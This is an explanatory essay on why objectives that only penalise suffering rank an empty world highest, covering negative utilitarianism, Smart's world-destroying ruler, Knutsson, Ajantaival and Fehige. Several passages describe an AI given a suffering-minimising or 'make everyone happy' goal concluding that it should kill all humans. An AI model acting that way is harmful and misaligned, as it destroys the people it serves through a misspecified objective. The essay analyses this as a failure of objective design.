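# Why objectives that only penalise suffering are maximised by an empty world

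## Why an objective made only of penalties ranks the empty world highest

Many rules for judging outcomes count only what is wrong. A hospital counts infections, a government counts people below a poverty line, and some moral theories count only suffering. Such a rule is a penalty-only objective if every term in it is zero or negative and every penalty needs a living being to bear it. No outcome can then score above zero. An empty world, meaning one with no being able to suffer, scores exactly zero because nobody is there to bear a penalty, so no populated world can score higher, however well its inhabitants live.

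The best-known penalty-only objective is negative utilitarianism, the moral view that we should minimise suffering and give happiness no independent weight. Philosophers have objected since the 1950s that, under this view, a ruler who could painlessly destroy humanity would have to do so. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, describes this as the most common argument against the view. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. But the result follows from the form of the objective rather than from any moral theory, so it also holds for a poverty index or a learning machine's reward signal that contains only penalties.

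Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give a short version of this argument in their standard AI textbook, which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes in discussing the duty of states to regulate AI. In Russell and Norvig's example, a designer sets a machine to minimise total human suffering over time. Because people will find some way to suffer even in paradise, the machine's best decision is to end the human race as soon as possible: "no humans, no suffering". The passage combines three distinct claims. The first is that the empty world scores at least as high as any other. The second, which relies on people suffering "even in paradise", is that every populated world scores strictly lower. The third, which Russell and Norvig leave unstated, is that ending the human race would not itself cause more suffering than it prevents.

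### Worlds, populations and the zero level

A choice can lead to any of several possible worlds. A world, w, is a complete account of how things go from the moment of choice onward. N(w) is the set of beings who are alive at some point in that period and able to suffer. For each being i in N(w), s_i(w) ≥ 0 measures how much i suffers in w, with 0 meaning no suffering. Past suffering is the same in every world still open to us, so leaving it out doesn't change how the worlds compare.

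The set N(w) contains only those whom the designer decided to count. The textbook's machine counts only humans, so it would treat a planet of suffering animals with no people as empty. Knutsson states the objection to negative utilitarianism in terms of killing "all humans or all sentient beings on Earth", but an objective can rank these two outcomes differently. If it also counts animals, killing every human leaves animal suffering in place and may even increase it.

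We also need a zero level, the welfare level at which a life or a moment adds nothing to the score. This is a substantial assumption, because many scales of welfare support only comparisons. They can tell us that a person is better off in one state than in another, and even that one difference is larger than another, but not whether she is well off or badly off in either. In *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, a study of the ethics of energy policy, Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995) argue that moral judgement needs this information. If a change brings small gains to many people and a loss to one, we have to know how badly off that one person ends up before we can judge the change.

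Adding 5 to every number on a comparative scale preserves all the comparisons, but it turns a life at −3 into a life at 2. The shift doesn't change the ranking of totals when the population is fixed. It can change the ranking a great deal when the choice affects who exists, because a person who doesn't exist has no number to shift.

Informed people also disagree about where the zero level lies. Knutsson reports the scores that two specialists gave for the lifetime welfare of farm animals in the United States, on a scale from −10 to 10. For chickens raised for meat, the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave 3 and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields gave −8. For dairy cows, they gave 4 and 0 respectively. Under a rule that penalises only lives with a negative balance, the penalty for each chicken would be zero using Norwood's score and 8 using Shields's. A rule that penalises every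 episode of suffering would give some penalty with either score, because a life scored at 3 overall still contains pain.

People who accept penalty-only objectives also disagree about what lies above zero. The philosopher David Pearce holds that happiness is real but that we have no moral obligation to create more of it. On his view, zero is partway up the welfare scale, and welfare above that point doesn't affect the score. Knutsson and Vinding, in a general introduction to ethical views that prioritise suffering, deny that welfare can rise above zero. They divide lives into flawed and flawless, and nothing can be better than flawless. Zero is therefore the highest possible level, and they add that people might rarely or never reach it. Both views use the same formula, but a pleasant and fairly ordinary day could score zero on Pearce's view and less than zero on Knutsson and Vinding's.

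### The proposition

The general form of a penalty-only objective is:

U(w) = −F(the suffering of everyone in N(w)), where F ≥ 0 and F(nobody) = 0.

F is any rule that turns a list of individual sufferings into a single number. The proof that no world beats the empty one takes two lines:

1. For every world w, F is zero or more, so U(w) ≤ 0.
2. For the empty world F is zero, so U(empty) = 0, and therefore U(empty) ≥ U(w).

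The proof does not require F to be a sum, to treat people equally, or to discount the future in any particular way. It therefore applies to all of the following ways of counting suffering in the literature, including the subtler ones.

| What F measures | Populated worlds that tie with the empty one |
|---|---|
| The sum of all suffering | Those in which nobody suffers at all |
| The suffering of the worst-off being | Those in which nobody suffers at all |
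| The sum of negative lifetime balances, after setting each person's pleasures against her own pains | Those in which every life comes out at zero or better |
| The sum of suffering beyond a threshold of severity | Those in which nobody passes the threshold |
| The number of people beyond the threshold | Those in which nobody passes the threshold |

The simple sum is the usual version. Knutsson uses it to define negative total act-utilitarianism, under which an act is right exactly when no available alternative would lead to a smaller total of negative well-being. The worst-off version corresponds to the position of Richard Ryder, who refuses to add up pain across individuals and looks to those who suffer most. The remaining three come from Arrhenius and Bykvist's catalogue of views that give all the weight to suffering and none to happiness as a separate good.

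In the version with lifetime balances, a person's pleasures can cancel her own pains but cannot raise her score above zero, so the world's total cannot rise above zero either. Arrhenius and Bykvist reject this way of counting for a different reason. Suppose someone has a past worth 20 and faces a future of pain worth either −18 or −1. Her lifetime balance would be 2 or 19. Both are positive, so both count as zero, and the rule ranks the two futures as equally good. Allowing happiness to cancel pain lets more worlds tie for first place, but none ranks above the empty one.

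Penalising more kinds of harm does not change this ranking. The philosopher Clark Wolf has proposed that "population choices should be guided by an aim to minimize suffering and deprivation" (quoted in Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point by point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*). Deprivation is broader than pain, but if it requires a person who goes without something, an empty world contains none of it.

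The wording of a goal is a poor guide to whether it is penalty-only. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) repeats an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in which the instruction is to make all people happy, and killing everyone carries it out, since with zero people all of them are happy. The instruction sounds positive. But "all people are happy" has the same meaning as "the number of unhappy people is zero", and that number is a penalty with F(nobody) = 0. A machine with the different instruction to make the total amount of happiness as large as possible would have no such solution available, as long as some populated world had a positive total. (It might of course have other unwelcome ones.)

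### When the empty world ties and when it wins alone

The proposition is only that no available outcome scores higher than the empty world. This case is called the empty-world optimum, and it includes ties. For the simple sum, the empty world ties with every populated world that is free of suffering. A planet of ten billion people who live long, untroubled and joyful lives scores zero, the same as a bare rock.

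Arrhenius and Bykvist use the example of a single patient to show how strange such a tie is. A woman has a weak heart, and a transplant would give her many more years without any suffering, each moment happier than any she has had so far. If pleasure and pain are the whole of welfare, a rule that counts only suffering ranks operating and not operating equally. They point out that it would also rank those extra years equal to killing her painlessly.

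The empty world is the only top-ranked world when every feasible populated world contains some suffering that F counts, however little. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson describes a case he calls Paradise with Suffering, in which the world has become a paradise but some suffering would remain, possibly mild and brief. If someone could kill everyone there instantly and painlessly, negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to do so, however good the paradise is.

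Under uncertainty, even a small chance of suffering is enough to rank a populated world below the empty one. Suppose that we rank policies by their expected score, and that keeping a certain population alive carries a one in a million chance of one unit of suffering. The expected score is −0.000001, so a certain route to the empty world that incurs no penalty would rank higher. A tie now requires the chance of suffering to be exactly zero, and it is hard to think of any population of feeling creatures for which anyone could promise that. This argument depends heavily on two assumptions, that F has no threshold below which suffering goes uncounted and that the route to the empty world incurs no penalty. A threshold would bring back many ties, although even a small chance of suffering beyond it would break them.

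### Penalties that nobody bears

The other condition, F(nobody) = 0, is just as necessary. Suppose we keep the simple sum but add a penalty of 100 when nobody is alive. Every term is still zero or negative, so no world can score above zero. But the empty world now scores −100, and ranks below a world in which four people suffer 8 units between them, which scores −8. An upper limit of zero therefore guarantees that the empty world ranks highest only if the empty world reaches that limit.

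No living being bears a penalty of this kind, so an objective that includes it is no longer penalty-only in the sense that matters here. The penalty also protects a population only until the population's total suffering exceeds it. If those four people together suffer 8 units every year and the score simply adds the years together, their total passes 100 in the thirteenth year, and the empty world again scores higher.

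Arrhenius and Bykvist argue that the empty world would still rank highest if the objective also penalised frustrating most people's wish to go on living. Their first reason is that a frustration exists only if somebody prefers a state of affairs and that state does not come about. After everyone has died, nobody prefers anything, so there is no frustration to count. Their second reason is that, even if the frustration counts, the suffering in continued existence would outweigh it. Even if each future person suffered only a negligible amount, the total over all future people would be large enough to exceed the frustration. They make the same argument about people who are already alive. Even if each of them has a long and very satisfactory life ahead, the many small pains in it could add up to more than the frustrated wish to live.

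The first answer is open to dispute, because one could say that the frustration belongs to the person who had the wish while alive, and that her death does not cancel it. On that view, a world emptied by killing receives a penalty, but a world that was never populated still scores zero. Arrhenius and Bykvist likewise conclude that a view that counts only the bad would imply that it would have been better if we had never existed, even where the frustrated preferences of the living count against eliminating humanity.

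Knutsson and Vinding allow for similar penalties. Someone who thinks that nothing is good can still think that destruction harms its victims, or that the act of destroying is bad in itself. On such a view, they write, it could be better to get rid of suffering peacefully and voluntarily, without destruction. These penalties lower the score of reaching the empty world by force, but not the score of an empty world that comes about in some other way.

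### Why a constant for the whole score changes nothing

Adding the same positive number to every world's score can lift scores above zero, but it cannot change their order. If an empty world scores 0 and another world scores −8, adding 100 to each gives 100 and 92, and the empty world still leads by 8. The problem is therefore that the empty world gets the highest possible score, whether that score is 0 or 100.

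Adding an amount for each person, unlike adding one to the whole score, can change the ranking. Suppose the world at −8 has four people who each suffer 2. If we add 3 per person, its score becomes 12 − 8 = 4. The empty world has nobody to receive the addition and stays at 0, so it now ranks lower. Adding only 1 per person would give the populated world 4 − 8 = −4, which is still below the empty world. The two worlds tie when the addition is 2, the amount each person suffers. If both worlds had four people, the addition would raise both scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

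An existence term is a positive amount added to the score for each person who exists, whatever their welfare. Including one takes the objective out of the penalty-only class and in effect moves the zero level. If the term is 3 per person, a life containing 2 units of suffering counts as 1 instead of −2. The placement of the zero level makes no difference when we compare ways of treating a fixed group of people, but it can determine the ranking when one of the options is to have no people. Conversely, subtracting 1 for each person would break every tie in favour of the empty world, even against a population that never suffered.

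### The best outcome and the best policy

A ranking of worlds does not by itself rank policies, because a policy takes time and people can suffer while it is under way.

Four people each suffer 2 units a year, 8 in total, and without intervention this will continue indefinitely, for them or for whoever takes their place. With a discount factor of 0.95, each year's suffering counts 0.95 times as much as the previous year's, so a constant yearly amount that continues forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times that amount. A cure would cause 20 units of suffering at once and leave the group with 0.1 a year in total from then on. Emptying the world at once is also possible, either by a painful method that causes 50 units of suffering or by a painless one that causes none.

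| Policy | Discounted suffering | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as they are | 8 / 0.05 = 160 | −160 |
| Cure them | 20 + 0.1 / 0.05 = 22 | −22 |
| Empty the world painfully | 50 | −50 |
| Empty the world painlessly | 0 | 0 |

If the world can only be emptied painfully, the cure ranks higher, with a penalty of 22 against 50. If the painless method is available, emptying the world ranks higher, with a penalty of 0 against the cure's 22. The painful method also ends with nobody in the world, and that last stage would score a perfect zero on its own, but the outcome includes the people who suffer on the way there, which makes it worse than the cure. This is consistent with the proposition, because an outcome in which four people die in pain is not an empty world.

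The cure's advantage depends on the numbers. With these figures, any method of emptying the world with a total penalty below 22 beats it. Discounting the future less can also reverse the ranking. If the discount factor is 0.999 instead of 0.95, the residue of 0.1 a year adds up to 100, the cure's total penalty is 120, and even the painful method is better at 50. The ranking switches at a discount factor of about 0.997. Without discounting, a residue that continues forever will eventually exceed any one-off penalty, and the textbook example comes close to describing this case. Adding up suffering over time also explains why the machine in that example acts "as soon as possible", since each year of delay adds another year's suffering to the total.

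The chance of failure counts against trying to empty the world. Suppose that the painless method works four times out of five and otherwise leaves everyone exactly as they were, with no second attempt and no cure. Its expected penalty is one fifth of 160, or 32, which is worse than the cure's. The break-even chance of failure is a little under 14 percent, and it would be lower if a failed attempt left the survivors worse off. Someone who accepts a penalty-only objective could therefore consistently oppose almost any real attempt to empty the world, while still agreeing that the empty world is the best outcome. That may not be reassuring, because the population's survival would then depend on how reliable the available methods are and how large a penalty they incur.

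### Three routes to the empty world

An empty world can come about by killing beings that can suffer, by not creating new ones, or by removing the capacity to suffer. All three routes end with the same score, but they differ in the suffering along the way and in the moral objections they raise.

Most of the philosophical argument has been about reaching the empty world by killing. A penalty-only objective penalises the pain, fear and grief that killing causes, but not death itself, so the thought experiments specify that everyone is killed painlessly and at the same time. Killing reaches the optimum only if it leaves the world empty. Knutsson describes cases in which someone kills all humans and replaces them with many more beings, who have more happiness and more suffering in total. This would be an improvement under traditional utilitarianism, which maximises happiness minus suffering,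 if the balance came out higher, but not under negative utilitarianism, because the replacement increases suffering.

The world can also be emptied by having no more children, which takes longer but doesn't require anyone to die early. Knutsson notes in a footnote that the philosopher David Heyd's version of the objection to negative utilitarianism involves no killing of others, only collective suicide and abstention from procreation. In the example of the four sufferers, if they live for another forty years without successors and nothing else changes, the discounted penalty is about 139, which is not much better than leaving things as they are. If they are also cured, it is about 21.7, slightly less than the 22 for the cure alone. So even if the painful method is the only quick way to empty the world, the best policy under this objective is to cure the four people and then let the population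 die out, assuming that childlessness causes no suffering of its own.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in a case that Knutsson and Vinding discuss, imagines a choice between creating a world where billions of people are ecstatically happy and one person has a brief toothache, and creating nothing. Negative utilitarianism implies that we should create nothing, which Hurka calls absurd. Knutsson and Vinding do not find such objections compelling, partly because real choices never take that form and partly because rival theories may have worse implications in equally abstract cases. A prohibition on killing would not avoid the implication, because nobody dies in Hurka's case.

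Many people accept some version of the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is strong reason not to create miserable lives but little or no reason to create happy ones. A penalty-only objective implies both halves, since a miserable life lowers the score and a life without suffering leaves it unchanged. But it also goes further than most of these people would want. If F is the simple sum, a very happy life with one toothache in it lowers the score too, so there is a slight reason not to create it.

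Removing everyone's capacity to suffer would bring the score to zero without reducing the population. If everyone is permanently unconscious, N(w) has no members and the score is zero. The score is also zero if everyone loses the capacity for pain and distress but keeps the capacity for pleasure, thought and affection. Most people would regard permanent unconsciousness as little better than death, while many might welcome losing only pain and distress as a cure. A penalty-only objective gives both outcomes the same score, so the choice between them would depend on which caused less suffering to bring about. Neither a ban on killing nor a requirement to keep having children would rule out either outcome.

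## Negative utilitarianism and Smart's world-destroying ruler

Negative utilitarianism began as a proposal about politics. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, his 1945 defence of liberal democracy, the philosopher Karl Popper suggested replacing the utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". His main reason was that suffering and happiness are not morally symmetrical. A person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, but there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. Popper also denied that pleasure can outweigh pain, especially when they belong to different people. In the passage that *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* reproduces, he adds that rational argument cannot settle this point.

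He also had practical reasons, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes. Planners who try to maximise happiness tend to impose their own idea of it on others, and to excuse present misery as necessary for future happiness. Misery is easier to recognise, and people who disagree about the good life can usually agree that poverty, war and disease are bad. Popper had in mind governments that reform one institution at a time and check the results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits him with the name "negative utilitarianism", although none of the passages it quotes from him contain the phrase.

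### The argument step by step

In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a short note in *Mind*, R. N. Smart replied with the example of a ruler whose weapon could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. He admitted that the example was fanciful, but thought it less so than it would once have seemed. Knutsson notes that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had made the same argument three years earlier against his own theory, on which good things cannot make up for certain evils.

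Smart's argument has seven steps, and the first four supply the conditions that put an empty world alone at the top of the ranking.

1. The ruler ought to do whatever leaves the least suffering. This makes the objective penalty-only.
2. The ruler can kill every human being instantly and painlessly. An empty world is therefore available, and reaching it incurs no penalty.
3. Once everyone is dead, nobody is left to suffer. The empty world therefore scores exactly zero.
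4. If the ruler does not use the weapon, the people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die naturally. Every other available outcome therefore scores below zero.
5. So the ruler has a duty to use the weapon.
6. Using it would be wicked.
7. So we should reject the principle in step 1.

Step 3, which Smart leaves unstated, holds only if the objective counts just humans or the weapon also kills the animals. He seems to have the second in mind, since he remarks that the ruler would be the saviour of the animals too. Step 4, which he calls "empirically certain", rules out a tie, so using the weapon is a duty rather than merely permitted.

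Step 4 is about people who are already alive. Otherwise, a defender could object that the argument relies on our confused intuitions about people who do not exist yet, and about whether preventing their suffering by preventing their existence does any good. Arrhenius and Bykvist consider this objection and reply that, if only pleasure and pain count, the argument works just as well for the present population alone, which is how Smart already words it.

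Smart also applies the principle to single deaths. On this principle, a painless killing would benefit the victim by sparing them all future suffering. The objections are the grief of the victim's family, the loss of a breadwinner, and the fear and disorder that would follow if anyone could kill. Smart answers that grief out of sympathy for the victim would be irrational, and that the state could keep order by licensing murders. His answer about grief is not convincing, because an objective that counts suffering has to count a mourner's suffering even if the grief is irrational. But the case for the world-destroying ruler doesn't depend on that answer, because killing everyone at once leaves nobody to grieve or be afraid.

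Step 2 could allow the killing to cause some pain. Smart suggests that the toothache and illness a man would otherwise suffer will usually far outweigh the pain of a brief stab in the back.

Smart thinks an ordinary utilitarian can explain why using the weapon would be wicked by pointing to the happiness in the lives the ruler destroys. In a footnote he suggests that conscious experience may also be so remarkable in itself that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it, though he finds this harder to fit into utilitarianism. This second reason would work much like an existence term, because the value of conscious experience would not depend on how well the lives went.

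### Whether the argument reaches Popper

Smart concedes that his example does not quite work against Popper, who has two other principles besides the one about suffering. Smart abbreviates them as "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", and a ruler who destroys humanity presumably violates at least one of them. He argues, however, that neither principle is basic, because we can justify both by the suffering they prevent. Even a kindly tyranny leads to misery in the long run, but a ruler who destroys humanity leaves no one to suffer later, so the justification does not apply in this case. Even if the two principles are basic, Smart thinks that anyone who takes reducing suffering seriously should let that goal override them.

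The point about the long run is good, and it applies to any rule justified only by the suffering it prevents later. The claim about overriding is much weaker. People can take a principle seriously without letting it always override others, and if the ban on tyranny is a principle in its own right, it is hard to imagine a clearer violation than a ruler destroying the world.

J. J. C. Smart wrote in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that his brother had "extracted" the theory from some remarks in Popper's book, and that charity should stop us from attributing it to Popper in that sense. Popper's wider political theory supports this reading. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought the central question of politics was how institutions can stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage, and giving one person sole control of a world-destroying weapon would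 be about the worst possible answer. The argument is therefore an objection to minimising suffering as the only basic principle, but not much of an objection to someone who, like Popper, puts suffering first in public policy and keeps other principles beside it.

### Views that give happiness no weight and views that give it less

Arrhenius and Bykvist divide the theories that give suffering extra weight into strong negativism, which gives weight only to suffering, and weak negativism, which gives happiness some weight but less than suffering. Only the strong views are penalty-only objectives, so only they guarantee that no outcome ranks above an empty world.

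A weak view can be written as happiness minus k times suffering, where k is greater than 1. Suppose that continuing the human race would produce 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. If k is 3, the score is 100 − 60 = 40, and the ruler should not use the weapon. If k is 5, the score is zero and the two options tie. If k is 10, the score is 100 − 200 = −100, and the weak view, like a strong one, implies that the ruler should use the weapon. Smart's conclusion therefore follows from a weak view only if the suffering, multiplied by k, exceeds the happiness. His premises don't establish this, because step 4 requires only that there be some suffering. For any finite k, enough additional happiness would reverse the verdict, whereas under a strong view no amount would.

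Arrhenius and Bykvist also class lexical views as weak. On these views, happiness counts but suffering takes absolute priority. If the priority covers all suffering, the ruler's choice is the same as under a strong view, because the two options differ in suffering and happiness could only break a tie. If it covers only certain severe kinds of suffering, as in Hedenius's theory, the argument also needs the premise that the future will contain some suffering of those kinds. Few people would doubt that premise about the actual world, but it would be false of a world where the worst remaining suffering was as mild as a common cold.

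Popper's own formula is one of the strong views when Arrhenius and Bykvist reconstruct it without his other political principles. He asks us to minimise avoidable suffering and to distribute unavoidable suffering as equally as possible. They take this to mean that we should find the options with the least total suffering and, if there are several, choose the one that distributes it most equally. The second step does not help the ruler's subjects, because destroying the world is the only option with the least total suffering, and it leaves no suffering to distribute.

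Arrhenius and Bykvist also object to strong negativism for a reason unrelated to extinction. They imagine a scientist who can cure happy people's colds only through experiments that cause a few subjects horrendous suffering. If enough people have colds, their minor discomforts add up to more than the subjects' agony, so the experiments reduce total suffering and strong negativism favours them. Giving all the weight to suffering therefore does not guarantee special protection for those who suffer most.

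### Killing everyone and replacing them

Philosophers who reject negative utilitarianism because of this argument often favour traditional utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total happiness minus total suffering. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism can also require killing everyone, if the beings who replace them would have a higher total of happiness minus suffering. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described a version of this problem in 1984, but according to Knutsson the academic literature has barely mentioned it since, while continuing to cite the argument against negative utilitarianism.

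In Knutsson's Suboptimal Earth case, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this is right if it would make total future well-being even slightly higher. In Suboptimal Paradise, the people to be killed live in a world without any suffering, and the only reason to replace them is that other beings could have slightly more well-being in total.

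The table compares the two theories in four cases. In each one the killing is painless, nobody outside is affected, and the only alternative is to leave everyone alone.

| Case | Negative utilitarianism | Traditional utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone, when the future would hold some suffering and more happiness | Required | Wrong |
| Kill everyone, when the future would hold more suffering than happiness | Required | Required |
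| Kill everyone in a paradise without suffering, and replace them with happier beings who do not suffer either | Permitted, because both options score zero | Required |
| Kill everyone, and replace them with beings who have more happiness, more suffering and a higher total | Wrong | Required |

The last row, where only traditional utilitarianism demands the killing, is Knutsson's best case. Suboptimal Paradise supports him less than it first appears to, because killing the inhabitants painlessly leaves the sum of suffering at zero. The killing is therefore also right under his own definition of negative utilitarianism, whether or not anyone replaces them.

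He also argues that killing to prevent something worse, as negative utilitarianism requires, is less objectionable than killing to create happier beings, which does not seem to him a sufficient reason for so serious an act. People find killing to prevent something worse among the easiest kinds to accept, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder others. The contrast has some force, but his examples are not much like the ruler's choice. The injured animal is better off dead and the gunman threatens other people, but neither may be true of most of the ruler's victims. Knutsson thinks that sentient beings on Earth, taken together, fare terribly badly, which would bring the ruler's choice closer to the vet's. But the strong view has the same implication for a world in which they fare very well and suffer only slightly.

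A utilitarian of either kind might say that good people should follow firm rules against killing instead of calculating, because calculation often goes wrong. Knutsson rejects this defence for both theories, because under either one the killing would still be right if it had the best results, even if a good person could not bring herself to do it. The most useful dispositions may also vary from person to person, and it might be best for a president or a dictator, who is in a position close to that of Smart's ruler, to be prepared to kill everyone in special circumstances.

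The parallel is a good defence against people who abandon negative utilitarianism for traditional utilitarianism because of the world-destroying ruler, and Knutsson claims no more than this. Someone who thinks killing everyone is wrong whatever the consequences can accept every row of the table and reject both theories. For that person, the parallel only shows that the objection also applies to traditional utilitarianism.

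The comparison with replacement cases also leaves out half of the original complaint, which is that Smart's ruler leaves an empty world after the mass killing. Knutsson deliberately concentrates on the killing, which he regards as the argument's distinctive feature. But the replacement cases end with a populated world, often a very happy one. Traditional utilitarianism ranks an empty world highest only when no available populated world has a positive total. J. J. C. Smart thought that a traditional utilitarian would have to be as pessimistic as Schopenhauer to want to destroy the world. Knutsson rightly answers that much less is needed, since the people alive now could be happy and the future total could still be negative. That verdict still depends on how the future would go, while a penalty-only objective ranks the empty world highest whatever the forecast.

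### Whether anyone should aim for an empty world

Ajantaival (2022, revised 2024) defends views he calls minimalist, on which value consists only in having less of something bad. He limits the defence to versions that count only the experiences of sentient beings, and he separates three questions: whether an empty world would be perfect, whether the best outcome for any hypothetical world would be to end instantly, and whether anyone should try to empty the actual world.

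He accepts that an empty world would be perfect, but points out that a world of completely untroubled lives would be equally perfect. Since far more people share that second ideal, he thinks it is misleading and needlessly divisive to present emptiness as the minimalist's only goal.

Ajantaival accepts that it would be better to end worlds that do contain some trouble. He first tries to remove two biases: a preference for whatever already exists, and a tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. Suppose Bob opposes giving pain relief to patients who lack it. If he also wouldn't take it away from patients who had it, his opposition may come from a preference for what already exists. In the same way, Ajantaival replaces the choice of whether to end a world with the choice of whether to create one exactly like it from that moment on. He concludes that,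 from the minimalist standpoint, it would be better not to create even a paradise like Hurka's with a single, almost negligible problem.

The change of question removes the killing. For a consequentialist nothing else changes, because both choices lead to the same future. People who think killing is wrong in itself will say this removes the main objection, but others will find the conclusion just as hard to accept without the killing, as Hurka did.

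Ajantaival then argues, as Knutsson does, that rival views have worse implications. Any view that lets happiness make up for suffering implies that we should give up an endless paradise of untroubled contentment for a sufficiently large paradise of intense bliss, even if the second one ended in an enormous hell. He also points out that if a world's future good and bad experiences balance exactly, every view that counts only experiences implies that ending the world is better than adding a pinprick. That is true, and many people would find it disturbing. But for a traditional utilitarian the pinprick is decisive only in worlds that happen to balance, whereas under a minimalist view it is decisive in every world otherwise free of trouble, however happy its people are.

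Ajantaival argues that, in practice, people who want to reduce suffering should not try to end the world. They have strong reasons to cooperate with people who hold other values, since nearly everyone wants to avoid the worst futures, and a group that tried to end the world would turn potential allies into enemies. Nobody knows how common life is in the part of the universe we could reach, or whether a civilisation from Earth would cause more or less suffering there than another civilisation would. A humanity wise and capable enough to end all suffering on Earth might also be able to prevent far more of it elsewhere. Ajantaival therefore recommends improving the lives that will exist and reducing the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. He also recommends a practically absolute commitment to nonviolence, partly because weakening norms against violence would make the worst outcomes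 more likely.

Knutsson adds that killing only humans would remove the one species that might learn to help suffering wild animals. Even if all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again. He also lists opposing considerations, mainly that extinction would prevent humans from spreading suffering into space.

These are serious reasons for a person not to attempt anything of the kind. They work by changing the estimate of how much suffering each choice would lead to. Nobody has reliable figures for this, but suppose that humanity would suffer 100 units over the rest of its history, and that there is a 1 percent chance its descendants would prevent 20,000 units elsewhere. The expected suffering prevented is 200 units, so humanity should survive. If the chance is a quarter of a percent, the expected figure is 50, and the same reasoning favours extinction. An equal chance that its descendants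 would cause 20,000 units elsewhere would cancel the benefit.

None of these reasons lowers the score of an empty world. Wild animals, distant civilisations and newly evolved species count against killing humanity because they would suffer afterwards, so the world would not be empty. The argument from cooperation depends on other people being around later to help or resist. Smart's ruler would leave nobody alive, and so need not consider their cooperation or the long-run effects of tyranny.

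Critics of negative utilitarianism have a reply that grants all the practical points. Suppose a developer becomes confident that its AI system would kill everyone painlessly and then use the Earth's resources without containing or creating anything that could suffer. A weak negativist could still object that the loss of future happiness outweighs the suffering prevented. A strong negativist would have to give no weight to anything the developer might build instead, except where it would prevent suffering elsewhere. Defenders often say their view leaves plenty of room for friendship, freedom and rights, because these help people avoid suffering or cope with it, but that kind of value disappears once no one is left who could suffer.

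The forecast in this example may well be wrong. Knutsson thinks extinction caused by advanced AI would be more likely than other kinds to lead to vast numbers of new sentient beings, because the system might expand beyond Earth and create them in pursuit of its goals. That gives a negative utilitarian a strong reason to fear this kind of extinction. But the objection is that the case for humanity's survival would then depend entirely on such a forecast.

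Knutsson's more fundamental answer to the charge that his view gives happiness no weight is to deny that welfare can rise above zero. When he considers his own experiences, including major accomplishments, he finds mainly relief, sometimes with excitement about what he will do next, and never anything he would call better than neutral. He accepts that other people describe their experiences differently. He thinks the disagreement comes down to basic judgements about how to classify an experience, and he is unsure what more anyone can say about it.

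## Fehige and Benatar: why good lives might count for no more than zero

Knutsson bases his case for a ceiling at zero on examining his own experiences, so it does little to persuade someone who finds something different in theirs. The philosophers Christoph Fehige and David Benatar argue for similar ceilings from comparisons that they expect most people to accept. Fehige's argument is about what people want, and Benatar's is about pleasure and pain. Neither has to deny that people enjoy their lives. Both conclude that creating even the best possible life is no better than creating nobody.

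### Fehige's pill

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, assumes that a world's value depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. A preference counts as satisfied if the world is the way the person wants it to be, even if she never finds out. He concludes that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference and not having that preference at all are equally good. He calls this view antifrustrationism and writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*).

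Fehige's best-known example appears in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz, 2023). We give Kate a pill that makes her wish that the tree closest to the Sydney Opera House were red. We also paint that tree red, so Kate has one more satisfied wish than before. Fehige asks whether we have done her a favour, and expects us to say no.

If satisfied wishes add nothing, the score of a world is:

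U = −(number of frustrated preferences)

The table compares this score with a more common one, which subtracts frustrated preferences from satisfied ones.

| World | Satisfied | Frustrated | Fehige's view | Satisfied minus frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody exists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One person, every wish satisfied | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The same person, one wish frustrated | 99 | 1 | −1 | 98 |

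On Fehige's view, the first two worlds tie and the third is worse than both. The view is a penalty-only objective with frustration in place of suffering, so the earlier proof applies to it unchanged. Weighting wishes by their strength could raise the third world's score from −1 to perhaps −0.01, if the frustrated wish were very faint, but not to zero. A populated world can tie with the empty one only if everybody in it gets everything they want, and no actual population has come close to that. Dietz calls the view radically pessimistic and notes that Fehige acknowledges and accepts this.

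### How far the pill example reaches

Kate seems to have gained nothing from the satisfaction of her wish. This might be because somebody else gave her the wish with a drug, because it has no connection with the rest of her life, or because its satisfaction gives her no pleasure. Only some of these explanations support a conclusion about preferences in general.

The artificial cause doesn't seem to be the explanation. If Kate had woken up one morning with the same wish, and the tree happened to be red, she would seem no better off than if she had taken the pill. Dietz also reports an example from the philosopher Chris Heathwood, in which you introduce a friend to a hobby or a dish that she comes to love. You caused her new desire, just as we caused Kate's, but most people would think that she has gained something.

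Fehige can answer that other things are not equal in the friend's case. The friend already wanted to enjoy herself, and the hobby helps her do that. Singer (2011) makes a similar distinction in *Taking Life*, a chapter of the third edition of *Practical Ethics*. We may take a walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite, because the appetite will add to a pleasure we want anyway. But we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there will be plenty of water to drink. Singer concludes that creating a preference and then satisfying it is in itself neither good nor bad.

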